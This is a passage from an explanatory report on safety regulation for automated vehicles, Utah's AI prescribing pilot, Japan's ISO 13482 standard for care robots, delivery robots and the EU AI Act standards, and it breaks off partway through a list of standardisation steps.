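Until NHTSA finishes those changes, a car without a steering wheel or pedals may fail existing standards, in which case its maker needs an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains the two kinds of exemption.

A General Exemption lets a company sell the vehicles or use them commercially. The company must show one of the following:

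- Meeting the standard would cause it substantial economic hardship, although it has tried in good faith.
- The exemption would help it develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- The exemption would help it develop a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering safety.
- The standard would block the sale of a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as those that comply.

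Before granting an exemption, NHTSA must publish the application, take public comments and find that the exemption serves the public interest. Makers of automated vehicles have usually relied on the statute's last three grounds for exemption. Exemptions on those grounds can cover no more than 2,500 vehicles in any twelve months.

A Special Exemption is quicker, because NHTSA grants it by letter, but it covers only purposes such as research and demonstration. From 2016 to 2025, the agency exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles this way. Companies that built their vehicles in the United States could not apply until April 2025. That August, Zoox received the first Special Exemption for an American-built automated vehicle. It covered demonstrations, which helps explain why Zoox's rides in Las Vegas were free at first.

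NHTSA used to set any conditions on a General Exemption once, for the whole life of the vehicle. Since June 2025 it has issued a separate "operational authorization" that it can change later. A company might start at low speed in one district, then get permission to drive faster or in more places as its software improves, or lose some permissions after a safety problem.

An exemption is the closest thing federal regulators have to a driving permit, but whether a company needs one depends on the car's controls. A robotaxi with a steering wheel can enter service under self-certification, with no federal conditions on where or how fast it drives. A car that runs the same software but has no steering wheel needs an exemption, and NHTSA can then set such conditions. As the agency rewrites its standards to fit cars without manual controls, fewer companies will need exemptions. Unless it adopts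 a driving standard first, it will lose a useful way to supervise them.

### The standards that engineers wrote for themselves

Private bodies had published safety standards for vehicle software long before any government had a rule on automated driving. The first two standards in the table come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the third from UL, an American safety organisation.

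| Standard | First published | Danger it addresses | What it asks of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2011 | Faults in electrical and electronic parts, such as a sensor that fails | Rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often it could arise and how easily a driver could control it; develop and test the riskiest functions most strictly |
| ISO 21448 | 2019, in full form 2022 | A system that works as designed but is not good enough, or that people misuse in foreseeable ways | Look for the situations that trigger dangerous behaviour, then change the design or restrict its use |
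| UL 4600 | 2020 | The whole vehicle, with no human driver to rely on | Write a safety case that covers a long list of subjects, and have an independent assessor check it |

Elaine Herzberg's death shows why ISO 26262 was not enough. No part of the car that killed her had broken, but its software, as designed, kept discarding the evidence that she was crossing the road. ISO 21448 is meant to address this kind of failure, but its first version came out only after her death.

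No American regulator had to use any of these standards. A 1995 federal law directs agencies to prefer private consensus standards over their own where practical, but it does not require them to regulate. UL 4600 would also be hard to turn into a federal vehicle standard, because those must by law be objective, so that two laboratories testing the same car reach the same result. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving. Assessors judge whether the company has made a convincing argument, and two assessors could reasonably disagree.

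Koopman, who has recommended these standards, was a principal author of UL 4600 and so has a stake in its success. Companies also want regulators to build on their existing work. Targeted News Service reported in October 2026 that an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, had urged NHTSA to base its planned guidance on industry best practices. That would save the agency years of work but would also give the companies a large part in choosing the rules they must follow.

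### Backup drivers and limits on place and speed

A person at the wheel can correct mistakes that nobody predicted, which no written rule can do. But this safeguard weakens as the software improves. Suppose a test car averages 25 miles an hour and its backup driver has to intervene once every 1,000 miles, or about once in a 40-hour working week. If the software becomes ten times better, the driver has to intervene about once in ten weeks, with a few seconds' notice, after some 400 uneventful hours. Few people can stay alert for that long, as the NTSB found in the Herzberg case. A second person in the car and regular checks of the cabin video help, but both cost money.

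Limits on speed protect the public even if everyone is inattentive. A car at 40 miles an hour carries about two and a half times as much energy as it does at 25, and needs more distance to stop. Limits on place let a company start on streets it has mapped and in weather where it has tested its cars.

These limits fail when conditions change inside the permitted area. In April 2026 a Waymo car in Texas drove into flood water, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Even on a street mapped as suitable for driverless cars, the car still has to detect flooding. The company also usually proposes the limits, so an outsider may not know which conditions it overlooked.

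### Insurance and liability

Nevada and California require companies testing self-driving cars to have $5 million in insurance or other security. That money can compensate people the cars injure, and a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to be careful. Liability doesn't need a technical standard in advance, because a court can judge each crash on its facts.

The threat of a lawsuit protects the public only if victims can afford to sue, which Nevada's trial lawyers doubted for cases that depend on a product defect. Other companies also learn little from a private settlement. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after her death, before investigators had published what went wrong. The threat is even weaker for start-ups, because a company with few assets has little to lose beyond its insurance.

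### The federal crash-reporting order

Before 2021, NHTSA often learned of crashes involving automated vehicles from news reports or the police. In June of that year it issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which requires named companies to report crashes to it. The agency used its existing power to demand information, so it did not have to wait for Congress or write a new regulation.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers Level 2 systems as well as automated driving systems. Companies must report what they hear even if they have not verified it, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). NHTSA has changed the order three times. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) describes the first change, and Walters and Watkins' *NHTSA Amends Standing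 General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (2023) describes the second.

| In effect from | Main requirements or changes |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | 108 companies must report the most serious crashes within a day of learning of them |
| August 2021 | Companies file through an online portal; little else changes |
| May 2023 | Less serious crashes get a five-day deadline; NHTSA redefines when a system counts as "engaged" |
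| June 2025 | The most serious crashes are due within five days and the rest monthly; companies no longer file empty monthly reports or, in most cases, duplicates |

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) sets out the current version. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't escape reporting because the software handed control to a person just before impact. For an automated driving system, the five-day deadline applies if the crash:

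- killed someone or sent anyone to hospital
- set off an airbag
- left a vehicle needing a tow
- involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user"

Other crashes with property damage must be reported monthly if the damage will probably exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle hit something rather than being hit. A minor bump from behind at a traffic light no longer has to be reported.

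NHTSA says the 2025 changes let its staff concentrate on crashes that need attention. The changes also allow some delay, and five days is long enough for a company to repair a car or for witnesses to forget details. From mid-June to the end of 2025, the agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. Its discussions with companies between June 2025 and July 2026 contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls, a good result for a safeguard that needed no new statute.

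The reports are much less useful for comparing companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. Suppose one company reports 50 crashes in 10 million miles and another reports 5 crashes in half a million. The second company crashes twice as often per mile, even though it reports a tenth as many crashes. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their crash descriptions confidential.

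The order depends on honest reports, and Cruise faced a criminal case for filing a false one. It also doesn't cover dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In July 2026, Waymo was facing scrutiny because its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reported that NHTSA's head also complained that month of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine for ten minutes may do more harm than one that dents a bumper, but it is unlikely to produce a crash report.

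The reporting arrangement is temporary. NHTSA needs approval from the White House budget office to collect the reports, and it has asked to extend that approval for another three years, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. NHTSA is also drafting a regulation to make the reporting duty permanent.

### A recall for a fault the permits had missed

A manufacturer must recall an unreasonably dangerous vehicle even if the vehicle violates no specific standard. The repair for a robotaxi is often new software, which the company can send to its whole fleet without asking thousands of owners to visit a garage. A recall can therefore fix a fault faster in a driverless fleet than in ordinary cars.

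In 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The company had held a California deployment permit since 2021, but the permit process had not kept cars that misread such a common change to the road off freeways. The problem was discovered through driving on public roads, and recall law required the company to fix it.

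California banned Waymo from highways in November, also because of construction zones, so the repair may have been incomplete. A recall repair is harder to verify without a performance standard. A company that recalls a car for a faulty airbag can test the replacement against a federal requirement. No equivalent test exists for construction zones, so neither the company nor NHTSA has an agreed way to show that new software has solved the problem.

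### How a safety case can fail

A safety case can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. The company makes a claim, such as "the car will avoid a pedestrian who crosses an unlit road outside a crosswalk". It then breaks the claim into parts and supplies evidence for each. The parts might be that the sensors detect the pedestrian in time, the software predicts her path and the brakes respond. A reviewer looks for gaps in the evidence. For example, if the software has never handled a person pushing a bicycle, the company has no evidence that it can predict that person's path.

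The method suits a young technology because the company can choose its own design, as long as it explains why the design is safe. It fails when people write the document to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, partly because those involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An expert reviewer who is free to refuse approval is therefore as important as the document.

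### The UN's global regulation

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules approved the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving. They are built around the safety case. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a manufacturer must:

- run an audited system for managing safety, from development until after the vehicles are on the road
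- show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible
- submit a safety case showing that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk
- monitor its vehicles in use and report significant incidents to the authorities
- fit a recorder that stores safety data

The vehicle must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than the average driver, whose record includes drunk and distracted driving, but the rules do not quantify it. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley quotes one requirement, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and points out that the draft set no objective, quantitative performance requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who helped to lead the drafting said the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict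 pass/fail tests. The world's vehicle regulators reached much the same position as California's DMV after ten years of work.

The forum approved two texts with different legal effects (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). One is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. It has been formally established, but it does not bind companies until a country puts it into national law. The other is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose members generally recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

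UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the new rules were expected to take effect in about a month. The UN Regulation will take longer, because an official notice by the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force around the end of January 2027.

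The United States voted for the UN regulation, but this did not change American law. Countries that joined the 1998 agreement are expected to start a national process for using a new regulation, and to explain in writing if they cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own rules. The regulation relies on arguments and audits, which fits badly with US law's demand for objective tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that China has told other countries it is writing a national regulation based on the UN draft, with more detailed provisions.

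### The American position in late 2026

The United States still has no performance standard for automated driving. NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it was starting work on one. It planned to make its first request for public comment in October, a step that comes before a proposed rule. No statute sets a deadline for the final standard. On 23 October, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) described the federal transport department as still working on a framework for automated vehicles.

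Two bills in Congress would add to NHTSA's role. Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February. It would clarify and expand the agency's authority over automated vehicles, and it aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a narrower bill on what companies must do when their cars encounter emergency crews at fires, crashes and road closures (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*).

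A single national framework would spare companies from complying with dozens of state laws. But if Congress ended the states' power to require permits while NHTSA's driving standard was still unfinished, the public would lose California's safety case requirement and its power to suspend permits, with no federal test to replace them. A bill could avoid this by keeping state permits in force until the federal standard took effect.

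### What the crash rates of driverless fleets show

A safe record on the road is the best evidence that the substitutes have been enough so far. Most of that evidence comes from Waymo.

Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, examined 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports under the federal order and compared them with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. Compared with the human rate, Waymo's cars had:

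- 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians
- 82% fewer that injured cyclists
- 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections
- 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, with a margin of uncertainty from 39% to 99%

Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used insurance claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in the same areas. Claims avoid some of the problems of police reports, because people often tell their insurer about crashes they never report to the police. But Waymo had only two injury claims, so a few more would have noticeably changed the injury percentage.

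These differences are too large to dismiss easily, and two kinds of data show the same pattern. But Waymo employees helped write both studies. Human drivers fail to report many minor crashes, so Kusano and colleagues had to estimate how many were missing. Their comparison also covered only city streets, not freeways, where Waymo later had its trouble with construction zones.

Neither study provides much evidence about deaths. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 56.7 million miles would produce about 0.6 deaths on average. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have about a 54% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone. The same problem led to their figure of 275 million miles.

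### Why crash rates cannot rank the states' laws

Waymo's engineering and Phoenix's easy roads may explain the company's record there better than Arizona's law does. How often people report crashes to the police may also vary by place, which would distort any comparison with human drivers.

Pooling the crash data from all the companies in a state would not isolate the effect of its law either, because a large company's low crash rate can obscure a small company's high one. Suppose a state's driverless cars cover 100 million miles, of which a careless company drives one million and crashes five times as often per mile as the rest. The state's overall crash rate rises by only 4%, less than a change of weather or road layout might cause. A stricter state that kept the careless company out would have avoided injuries, but its overall crash rate would be almost the same.

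A better study would follow the same companies in the same city before and after a change in the law, and compare them with a similar city elsewhere. California's rules of April 2026 may make this possible if companies report their miles and near misses as well as their crashes. Researchers would still have to account for software that improves every few weeks.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Medicine offers a different way to use human backups. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from a company called Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), supervision loosens in stages:

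| Stage | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which reduces the harm a mistake can do.

A doctor is also much better placed than a backup driver to catch a mistake. Each prescription is a separate decision that can wait a few minutes, while a driver must notice one bad moment in many hours of good driving and react within seconds. The doctor may still start approving prescriptions without much thought, especially if the first 80 were all fine.

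The early stages can reveal common errors but may miss rare ones. If doctors find no errors in 100 cases, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 cases without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. But if the system makes a harmful choice once in every 1,000 cases, there is about a 61% chance that none appears in the first 500. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would not be for heart drugs, and the state would need many more reviewed cases before it reduced supervision of those.

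Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 made such pilots possible by creating a state Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company and the agency that normally regulates its field. An agreement can relax the state's enforcement of its rules against the company, for example by reducing fines or allowing time to correct a violation. In return, it limits the users and places involved and lists the safeguards the company must keep. To qualify, the company must show that the likely benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks and that it has a plan to monitor those risks. The state cannot waive federal law on drugs or medical devices.

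The statute contains no technical standard for a prescribing system. Officials write the conditions for each product, much as NHTSA now does for vehicles with exemptions. As passed in 2024, the act limited an agreement to 12 months, with one extension of up to 12 more. A company therefore cannot rely on temporary terms indefinitely, and once the state has the pilot's results, it has to decide whether to change its permanent rules.

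## Why did Japan's safety standard for care robots take so long?

Engineers were testing walking robots on public roads in Japan by 2004, but the first international safety standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, did not appear until 1 February 2014. The chairman of the group that wrote it had expected it in 2012. Much of the delay came from a vote that drew so many comments that the group had to hold another vote. The group also had no agreed figures for how hard a robot can safely press on a frail person, and it finished the standard without them.

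### Special zones for testing

Japan's special zones let a region relax particular national rules to try something out. Fukuoka obtained the first one for robots in 2003. *Intersection of "Tokku" Special Zone, Robots, and the Law* (Weng et al., 2015) examines Waseda University's experiments with two-legged robots on public roads there between 2004 and 2007. One of the robots could carry a person. The main legal obstacle was the Road Traffic Act, which requires police permission for experiments on a road. The zone made that permission easier to get, but it did not provide a test of whether a walking robot was safe.

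Small ride-on vehicles were harder to fit into the law. Japan's Cabinet Office explained in slides from 2020 that neither the Road Traffic Act nor the Road Transport Vehicle Act had a clear place for them, so nobody could use them on public roads. A special zone in Tsukuba, a science city near Tokyo, allowed trials from June 2011. Companies brought Segways, Toyota's Winglet and a Hitachi vehicle called Ropits, and in July 2015 the government extended the scheme to the whole country. In the 2020 slides, nine years after the trials began, the Cabinet Office reported no progress in relaxing the rules for robots that travel on public roads, and Japan had not moved from testing to deployment.

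The zones did little to help makers of robots that lift patients out of bed, because those robots don't operate on roads. The makers needed a way to show nursing homes that their robots were safe.

### Guidelines, then a national project

In May 2006 a policy study group, ロボット政策研究会 (2006), called for safety guidelines for "next-generation" robots and a centre to collect accident reports. The economy ministry (METI) had a draft by the following April. According to UPI's *Japan drafts rules for advanced robots* (2007), the draft defined risk as a combination of how often a danger occurs and how serious it is, and called for every advanced robot to log the injuries it caused. Such logs could have supplied the evidence that engineers lacked, but only after robots were in use.

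The guidelines METI issued in 2007 set out general principles, but manufacturers still had nowhere to take a finished robot for approval. *「生活支援ロボット実用化プロジェクト」（事後評価）プロジェクトの概要* (菅原, 2014), a review of the project that followed, notes that at the start there was no international safety standard for service robots and no organisation to test or certify them. It concluded that private companies would not fill these gaps on their own.

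NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial research, therefore ran a five-year project from fiscal 2009 to 2013. It set up a centre in Tsukuba where companies could have a robot's stability, durability and behaviour in collisions tested. The Japan Automobile Research Institute did the testing, the Japan Robot Association handled proposals for standards, and the Japan Quality Assurance Organization prepared to issue certificates. Project members also wrote the draft that Japan submitted to ISO.

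Japan had commercial reasons to work on the standard. A company that helps to write a standard can design its products to meet it before foreign rivals do. In a recent project outline, the Japan Robot Association (JARA) says it takes part in ISO's work in order to keep out provisions that would disadvantage Japan and to help the country's robot industry grow.

### The planned dates

In a May 2011 journal article, Gurvinder Virk, who chaired ISO's working group on personal care robots, gave a date for the standard. A newsletter from euRobotics, an EU-funded project, recorded how that date later changed.

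| Date of forecast | Expected publication | State of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | 2012 | In preparation |
| February 2012 | 2013 | First vote finished, second vote planned |
| August 2012 | Mid-2013 | Second vote under way |
| January 2013 | Mid-2013 | Technical text settled |
| *Actual date* | *1 February 2014* | |

The standard was therefore at least 13 months later than Virk (2011) had expected in *The emergence of personal care and medical robots*, and about seven months later than the last forecast. It was still on time by the project's own schedule, because NEDO's register, *「生活支援ロボット実用化プロジェクト」事業原簿*, set the project's final targets for fiscal 2013, which ended in March 2014.

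When Calo pointed to Japan's long-promised standards in June 2011, the working group still expected to finish the following year.

### A second vote

ISO writes standards by consensus among national standards bodies, a procedure much like the European one. euRobotics' *Newsletter* (2012) explains that each country can propose to change, delete or add text when a draft goes out for a vote, and that experts then go through the comments at international meetings. The working groups usually hold these meetings three times a year. Eight countries were taking part in the work on robot standards at the time, including Japan, Germany, China and the United States.

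The draft of ISO 13482 became public in the autumn of 2011, according to METI, and passed its vote in February 2012. But countries had sent in so many comments that the group drafting the standard would have to rewrite much of it. That vote is usually the last chance to propose technical changes, so if the group had published the rewritten draft directly, countries could not have corrected text they had never seen. After restructuring chapters and adding new material, the group therefore held an extra vote from 26 July to 26 September 2012, as euRobotics reported that August. euRobotics' *Newsletter* (2013) described the changes as "massive".

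The extra vote explains the move from 2012 to 2013, but not the remaining delay. The group settled the last technical comments in Seoul in October 2012, yet publication took more than 15 months after that. Only editorial changes were possible during that time, so the cause was probably procedural rather than technical.

Some researchers thought the group was going too fast. In 2010 a robotics researcher wrote on the blog Hizook that nobody yet knew which design features made a home robot safe. The researcher, who had kept a large mobile robot with an arm at home, imagined a standard that required ultrasonic or infrared sensors around a robot's base, which would add needless cost to a robot that already had a good 3D camera. The researcher also complained that none of the many personal-robot researchers they knew had heard of the draft. The rounds of comment that delayed the standard were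 one remedy for this lack of awareness, though only experts appointed by a national body could vote or propose changes.

### How hard a robot may press

Factories traditionally protect workers from industrial robots by keeping the two apart. That doesn't work for care robots, because a machine that lifts a patient has to push on the patient's body. Virk noted in 2011 that there were no internationally agreed safety requirements for robots that touch people or apply appreciable force to them.

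To set a limit on force, engineers need to know how much force causes pain or injury, which varies with the part of the body and the person. A grip that a healthy 30-year-old barely notices might bruise a woman of 85 or break one of her ribs. Researchers can measure pain in healthy volunteers, but they cannot ethically injure frail people to find out how much force they can withstand.

Another ISO group was working on a similar problem for factory robots that share a space with workers. It took figures from medical literature and tests of pain tolerance, and was still developing its limits in January 2013. Those limits were for workers, who are mostly healthy adults and can usually pull away.

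The lack of injury data probably weakened the care robot standard more than it delayed it, because the group published without waiting for better data. The summary of ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) warns that no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed for collisions. The introduction suggests that future editions might include fuller figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women. The standard therefore had the least data on some of the people care robots are most likely to touch.

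### Machine or medical device

A wearable robot that supports a nurse's back during lifting is a machine. A robot with much the same motors and frame may be a medical device if it helps a stroke patient learn to walk again. Medical devices face different laws and tests. In Europe at the time, separate directives covered machinery and medical devices, each with its own family of standards.

In 2011, Virk's article listed the difference between care robots and medical robots as an open question. ISO's group had set up a study group on medical robots in October 2009, which later became a joint group with the body that writes standards for medical electrical equipment. This let the care robot group leave medical robots out of its standard, but it also meant that companies whose products could serve both purposes faced two sets of requirements. Cyberdyne, the Japanese maker of a wearable robot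 called HAL, obtained certification under both.

Nothing in the record shows how many months this question cost. Dividing the work probably kept it from holding up ISO 13482 for longer.

### What ISO 13482 requires

The 2014 standard covers three types of robot:

- mobile servant robots, which move around and do tasks such as fetching objects
- physical assistant robots, which support or strengthen a person's body, including wearable ones
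- person carrier robots, which take people from place to place

The standard excludes toys, flying robots, boats, industrial robots, military robots, medical devices and robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres an hour.

A manufacturer starts with a risk assessment. For a robot that lifts patients, its engineers list what could go wrong, such as the battery dying in mid-lift, an arm squeezing too hard or the robot tipping over. They estimate how serious and how likely each harm is, then try to remove the danger through design, for example with a joint that locks when the power fails. If some danger remains, they add protective measures such as a force limit or an emergency stop, and warn the user about what is left.

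The standard includes requirements for particular dangers, including battery charging, sharp edges, navigation errors and incorrect decisions by the robot. It also requires safety functions, such as stopping or controlling speed, to be reliable enough for the risk they address. But it doesn't say how much pressure on a patient's ribs is too much, so companies have to decide that for themselves.

METI had planned a further part with practical test methods. ISO published a separate technical report on these methods in 2020, six years after the standard. According to ISO, even with the report, each manufacturer chooses tests and settings based on its own risk assessment, and may decide that tests outside the report are acceptable. Two companies with similar robots could therefore run different tests.

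Certification provides an outside check on these choices. Under Japan's scheme, according to other Cabinet Office slides, the certifier first examines how the company manages its design work and whether the design is sound. It then inspects quality control at the factory and tests the product. After granting the certificate, it continues to monitor the company.

### Who was certified, and whether sales followed

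Cyberdyne received a certificate based on the draft standard on 27 February 2013, almost a year before ISO published the final text. Certificates under the final text followed on 17 February 2014, 16 days after publication. Japan had built the test centre and trained certifiers during the years of drafting, so companies lost almost no time once the standard was out.

The 2020 slides list some of the products certified under the final text:

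| Product | Company | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Resyone, a care bed that turns partly into a wheelchair | Panasonic | 1 April 2014 |
| HAL for supporting workers | Cyberdyne | 30 September 2014 |
| Robot Assist Walker | RT Works | 14 July 2015 |
| Walking Assist | Honda | 21 July 2015 |
| SASUKE, which lifts and moves patients | Muscle | 14 December 2016 |

By September 2020, 17 types of device had certificates, or fewer than three for each year since publication.

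The government had hoped for a large market. *Human Assistant Robotics in Japan* (Neumann, 2016) cites a 2010 forecast by METI and NEDO that sales of nursing care robots would grow from 16.7 billion yen in 2015 to 54.3 billion in 2020. The government's target for 2020 was 50 billion yen. Neumann's slides described care robots in 2016 as only beginning to spread, while cleaning and warehouse robots were already well established.

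Neumann also reports that worldwide sales of robots for people with impairments rose by 542% between 2013 and 2014, the year ISO 13482 appeared. But the market was tiny, many of the buyers were outside Japan, and a single year's increase can't show that the standard caused it.

Price and insurance probably mattered more to buyers than a certificate. In April 2016 the health ministry changed its guidance so that Japan's long-term care insurance could cover motorised walkers that help uphill and brake downhill. METI had set aside 2.05 billion yen for trials in care homes. It paid half or two-thirds of the cost of making and installing the robots, and the whole cost of training staff and measuring results.

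Outside evaluators reached a similar view in NEDO's evaluation. They praised the national project for creating a certification system, but warned that proving a robot safe does not directly lead people to use it. They wanted more examples of certification helping a business, as well as criteria for which accidents society should tolerate in return for the benefits of robots, which engineers cannot settle alone.

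### Rules for the people who run the robots

A safely designed robot can still hurt someone if a restaurant never checks its brakes or a care home doesn't train its staff. ISO 13482 is written for manufacturers and suppliers, so Japan wrote another standard, JIS Y 1001, for businesses that use robots to serve the public. AIST, a state research institute that took part in developing the standard, announced it in *New JIS as Safety Standards for Robot Services Established* (2019). JIS Y 1001 requires these businesses to assess risks, train employees and manage safety while the robots are in use.

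Japan then took the idea to ISO, where discussion of an international version had begun by September 2020. ISO published the result, ISO 31101, on 10 November 2023. According to METI's *New International Standard for Safe Operation of Service Robots* (2023), a business must identify possible accidents, such as a robot running into a customer, and their likely causes, such as worn brakes. It must also pay attention to bystanders who know nothing about robots.

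The international stage took a little over three years. Starting from a finished national standard probably helped. The subject probably helped too, because a rule that staff need training can be written without knowing how much force breaks a rib.

Japan used the same route for wearable robots. It published a national standard for them in 2016, and its experts visited the main countries in the ISO group to argue for an international one, according to AMED, the country's medical research agency. The current revision of ISO 13482 has a full chapter on wearable robots.

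### The revision and home humanoids

Work on the revision began on 15 November 2021, according to *Robotics*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. Countries voted on a draft between August and November 2024. ISO registered the final draft on 24 July 2025, but it was still awaiting approval in mid-2026. The revision has already taken about as long as the five-year project that led to the original standard.

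ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft that countries voted on, covers robots used at work as well as at home. It adds requirements for cybersecurity, data privacy and robots that use lifts, and drops the chapters on robots that carry people.

Companies are now preparing to sell humanoid robots for the home, and the standard suits them poorly. Cutting the power usually makes a wheeled robot safer, but it may make a two-legged robot fall on the person next to it. A standards study group of IEEE (2025), an engineers' association, pointed out that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without actively balancing.

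Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean research institute, raises a broader objection in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Lee argues that people and robots change each other's behaviour, so nobody can judge safety by examining the robot alone. For example, a robot might steady an elderly man several times, and he starts to lean on it. If it then treats his weight as a collision and backs away, he could fall even though every part worked as designed. Lee says the standard acknowledges such dangers but lacks binding criteria, test methods and enforcement for them.

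Lee's criticism goes too far as a description of the whole revision. The 2024 draft has sections on verification for most types of hazard, a mandatory annex on how well safety functions must perform, and sample methods for checking braking distance and boarding a lift. ISO also has no power to enforce standards, so the complaint about enforcement applies to governments. But the criticism is right about dangers like the robot that backs away from the man leaning on it, which none of those tests would catch.

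Lee also objects that older people, the main intended users, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. Deciding whose way of walking counts as normal is, in Lee's view, as much a value judgement as an engineering one. Lee's objection resembles the one made on Hizook 16 years earlier, except that the people left out are now users.

Japan is trying to fill some of the gaps. The robot association planned to propose, by fiscal 2025, ISO test methods for soft covers that detect contact and absorb impact. The country's AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan) has looked at harm that a force limit cannot prevent. Its *Implementation of AI Safety Evaluation in the Robotics Field* gives the example of a café robot that recommends alcohol to a child, or agrees to bring a guest 100 cups. In July 2026 the institute published a guide to evaluating such robots, *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド*.

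### Delivery robots on the pavement

For delivery robots, Japan amended its Road Traffic Act. The amendment, which took effect on 1 April 2023, created a class of "remote-controlled small vehicles" that may use pavements at up to 6 kilometres an hour. Operators must notify the local authorities in advance but do not need a permit for each trial.

The companies wrote the detailed safety standards through the Robot Delivery Association, which they formed in early 2022. Its members included Panasonic, Honda and Rakuten, and it produced the standards and a scheme for checking robots against them in roughly a year. ISO 13482, the care robot standard, took almost five years from the start of the national project.

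The association had an easier job. A delivery robot is supposed to avoid touching people, so its makers could do without most of the injury data needed for care robots. The law's speed limit also directly limited the harm a robot could do. At 6 kilometres an hour, a robot has about one-eleventh of the kinetic energy it would have at 20, the maximum speed that ISO 13482 covers. And because the association was Japanese, it did not have to win over seven other countries or hold an international vote.

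The date in the law also gave the companies a reason to hurry, because they wanted to start deliveries. But they wrote the requirements for their own products, with less outside scrutiny than an ISO draft receives. An international standard may eventually provide some of that scrutiny. The revised ISO 13482 leaves self-driving cargo carriers to a separate standard, IEC 63281-2-2, and sets no requirements for robots in road traffic.

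Some questions about supervision were still open after the law took effect. AISI Japan chose these vehicles as a test case, in which people remotely oversee ten robots with help from AI. The project is examining how well the operators notice trouble and which decisions they, rather than the software, should make.

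## Why were the EU AI Act's technical standards late?

In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects related to high-risk AI, and gave them until April 2025. They adopted the first, on quality management, in July 2026, and the rest were still unfinished that October. The 23-month deadline was optimistic, since a single standard for care robots had taken almost five years. Most of the delay came before any vote, while experts were deciding what the standards should say and drafting them.

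### How a legal duty becomes a cited standard

EU product law has worked in two layers since 1985. Legislation states "essential requirements", and standards supply the technical detail. The accounts by the European Commission and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* describe roughly these steps for the AI Act:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that names the subjects and the legal requirements to cover. They may decline it.
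2. Experts write a draft in a committee called JTC 21, which the two organisations set up in June 2021. The experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend meetings and advise on the law, but do not draft.
3. The draft goes to an "enquiry", in which national bodies vote on it and send comments.
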